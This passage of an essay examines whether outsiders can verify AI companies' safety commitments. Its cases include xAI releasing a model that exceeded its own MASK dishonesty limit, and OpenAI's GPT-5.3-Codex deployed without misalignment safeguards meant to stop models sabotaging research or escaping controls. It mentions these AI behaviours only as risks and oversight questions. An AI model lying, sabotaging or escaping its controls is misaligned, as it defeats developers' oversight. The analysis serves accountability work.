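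Google's zero for sharing information with governments may also be misleading. Google DeepMind had apparently given the UK AI Safety Institute access to two Gemini models, according to AI Lab Watch's survey of outside evaluators. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed themselves, and they found no lasting arrangement in Google's own documents.

A zero for public reporting is more serious, because in commitment 6 the companies did promise to publish reports, which they said should include the results of adversarial testing. Google's Gemini technical report described three types of external testing but did not give the results, so the researchers gave Google no point.

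Even then, a critic would have to show that the model was within the scope of the commitments, which in the July 2023 text meant more powerful than the industry frontier. The critic would also have to show that the researchers' standard matched the promise. The researchers gave OpenAI a zero for limitations because its o1 system card described several safety challenges but was not comprehensive. In the White House text, companies had promised to cover only "significant limitations", and OpenAI could argue that it had done so.

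Points can also mislead, because companies earned some of them by showing that they had a way to share information, without showing what they shared. Companies earned the point for sharing information with other companies by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments by having agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done about each part. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside its actions, but noted that the page did not show the company had met them. Such a page would at least save researchers from searching hundreds of documents and guessing what missing information means.

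### What watchdogs and reporters could establish

Until September 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch maintained a public page recording the commitments that AI companies had made. The page helps outsiders with the first step, finding out what a company promised, but it doesn't show whether the company kept its promises.

Outsiders could settle some questions by reading public documents. At the White House, companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their AI systems, a practice known as a bug bounty. A year after the pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported Stein-Perlman's finding that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. Anyone could check this in the program's terms.

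Yet Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounty, saying the company had expanded the program to include model issues. OpenAI may have changed the terms between the two checks, but the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023, so the reviewers may instead have reached opposite conclusions about the same terms.

Outsiders could not tell from public evidence whether OpenAI was keeping a pledge it made in July 2023. The company had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling very advanced AI. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the site's launch post, argued that the minimum needed to keep the pledge was "quite little". If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the total. The comments also included a secondhand report that the research team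 had a relatively large amount of computing power. To check, outsiders would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much the team received.

Stein-Perlman had noticed that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, which the White House commitments specifically mention. When the news publication Transformer asked Meta directly, a spokesperson confirmed that the company ran no specific test for this, but said that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. It is less clear whether Meta broke the commitment, since it could have argued that its models were not more powerful than the industry frontier.

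Transformer could not find out what the companies' red-teamers had discovered. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for.

Reporters can also talk to insiders, whose accounts Wang and colleagues excluded. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The account was worrying, especially because OpenAI had released GPT-4o without a scorecard. But OpenAI's Beta framework set no minimum time for testing, so even if the account was accurate, it would not have shown that the company had broken its rules.

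In February 2025, just after the deadline for companies to publish the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. The group now runs Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

Its clearest case concerns xAI, which makes the Grok models. As Gallagher describes it, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. Both the limit and the score were public, so outsiders could see that the model exceeded the limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objected that the danger of losing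 control was, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own.

Watchtower is less useful for judging how often companies keep their promises, because it collects suspected violations instead of a representative sample. It also depends on companies publishing enough for outsiders to suspect a violation. xAI could have avoided this dispute by setting a vaguer limit or not publishing the score.

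Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers said all three, along with Meta, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. Readers can check that by comparing the old and new texts. But they can't tell from a grade whether a company followed the rules it still had, since a company that sometimes breaks a strict framework might deserve the same grade as one that always follows a weak framework.

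### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one rule

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI and Google of breaking their frameworks with new releases. Both cases fell under later versions of the 2023–2024 frameworks.

OpenAI's case concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as high-risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. Version 2 of its framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the high level in cybersecurity. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or escaping its controls.

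The Midas Project accused OpenAI of using GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI's own system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring how staff used the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal use.

OpenAI argued that it had not needed the safeguards. In a note in the card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

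The argument depends on a table in which OpenAI lists the risks of each capability in one column and the required safeguards in the next. In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI warns in the risk column that a model able to get past its controls could undermine the company's other protections. The warning begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the safeguards column does not include that condition.

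OpenAI's reading makes some sense. The safeguards in the row are presumably meant for the risks in the same row, and the only one of those risks that involves a misaligned model also involves long-range autonomy. A model that can't work alone for long might not pose that risk.

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi wrote that the passage was unambiguous and that the policy it described had been the right one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting it had neither followed nor updated its plan.

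Another part of the framework supports the critics. In a second table, OpenAI says it may require a misalignment report for any model that has long-range autonomy and reaches the high level in a tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would largely repeat this provision. OpenAI could answer that the second table lists only "potential" responses, while the first makes one of them compulsory. On balance, the critics' reading fits the text better, although OpenAI's account of what it meant is believable.

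The two sides also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinions of its own experts, but admitted that it had no robust test for it. thezvi argued that OpenAI should therefore have assumed that the model had the ability, as it had done for cybersecurity.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, a security company. In Irregular's other tests, when the model stopped before solving a challenge, often because it had given up or asked for hints,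 the testers made it continue. OpenAI had not set a score at which a model would count as having long-range autonomy, so readers could not tell which results mattered more.

The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires companies to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which can choose their own safety plan and change it as needed.

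OpenAI could have avoided the argument by changing the rule before it used the model widely. It said it had only "recently realized" the wording was a problem, and it explained its interpretation in the same document that announced the model. Gallagher noted that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a release.

### Was Gemini 3 Deep Think a new model?

Google's case came a few days later, and outsiders had much less information about it. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

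Google's framework required it to run evaluations if an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new ones. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the existing Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google added that it had run extra safety evaluations and that these supported the decision to launch.

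Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. This suggested to the Midas Project that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people had been using an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The timing suggests a new underlying model but doesn't prove it. A model can score much higher when it has more time to reason, so changes to Deep Think could have caused the jump. The previous version of Deep Think would also be a fairer comparison for the update than the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

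Google's defence also has a weakness, because the rule depends on whether an update improves performance, which can happen without a new model. If the improvement was large enough, Google needed to run new evaluations even if its account of the model was accurate.

Google says it did run some evaluations. The rule the Midas Project quoted required Google to run evaluations but not to publish them, so Google may have kept its promise whichever model it was using. To check, an outsider would need to know what the extra tests covered, when Google ran them and which model it tested. thezvi complained that Google had released the update without any discussion of safety.

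Readers knew which safeguards OpenAI had in place and could argue about whether the rule required more, whereas in Google's case they did not know which model they were arguing about. OpenAI still faced the more serious accusation, partly because it had disclosed more. thezvi wrote that the law was in effect punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them.

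### Which of the first promises could outsiders check?

The table below applies the four questions from the start to eleven promises in the first frameworks.

| Promise | Rule known? | Trigger visible? | Response visible? | Would a breach come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | | | | |
| Anthropic: publish a card for each significant new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: show current risk ratings in its framework | Yes, but with no date | None needed | Yes | Yes, eventually |
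| **Partly checkable** | | | | |
| Anthropic: share test results after release, where possible | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if readers know of the missing test |
| Anthropic: note changes to its policy before making them | Yes | Only changes to the text | Yes | Not if practice changed but the text did not |
| OpenAI: release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if outsiders could disprove the rating |
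| OpenAI: give governments access to new models | Vague | Yes | Sometimes | Only if someone involved spoke |
| **Uncheckable** | | | | |
| Anthropic: test after every fourfold rise in effective compute | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic: pause training if security falls behind | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: strengthen security for models rated high before safeguards | Yes | Partly | No | Perhaps after a theft |
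| OpenAI: have independent auditors check its evaluations | No set frequency | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind: pause or add protocols if safeguards are not ready | Unclear until 2025 | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, OpenAI's promise to show its ratings had no date, but it counts as checkable because anyone could see that the scorecard section was still blank when OpenAI replaced the document.

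The two checkable promises are both promises to publish something, so outsiders can check them by looking for the publication. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, outsiders could see at once that it was missing. But they could not have established any of the four lapses that Anthropic admitted in October 2024, all of which concerned its testing.

Tests, security measures and pauses in training happen inside the company, and a company that skipped a test could leave that out of its own reports. To tell whether Anthropic should have paused training, an outsider would have needed to know what an unfinished model could do and how well Anthropic was protecting it.

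Even a promise to publish is harder to check when it has a loose exception, so Anthropic's promise to share results "where possible" is lower in the table than its promise to publish model cards.

Publication can also make other promises easier to check. OpenAI's duty to protect against misalignment concerned what happened inside the company, and critics could examine it only because OpenAI described its monitoring in a system card. Similarly, critics could check xAI's limit on dishonest models only because xAI published the score as well as the limit. Without the score, that limit would have been as hard to check as Anthropic's rule on effective compute.

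The promises that protect people most are harder to check than some others. A company could publish a model card for every model and still skip its tests or protect its model weights poorly. It would also have a reason to favor work that outsiders can see. In the White House study, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but most showed no evidence of how they protected their model weights. Wang and colleagues attributed the reporting on capabilities to market forces.

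A pause is easy to check if it concerns something public. Anyone can tell whether Anthropic has ended the pause in general releases that it began in November 2026, because a new model would appear on sale. But outsiders can't see whether the company has kept training stronger models during the pause.
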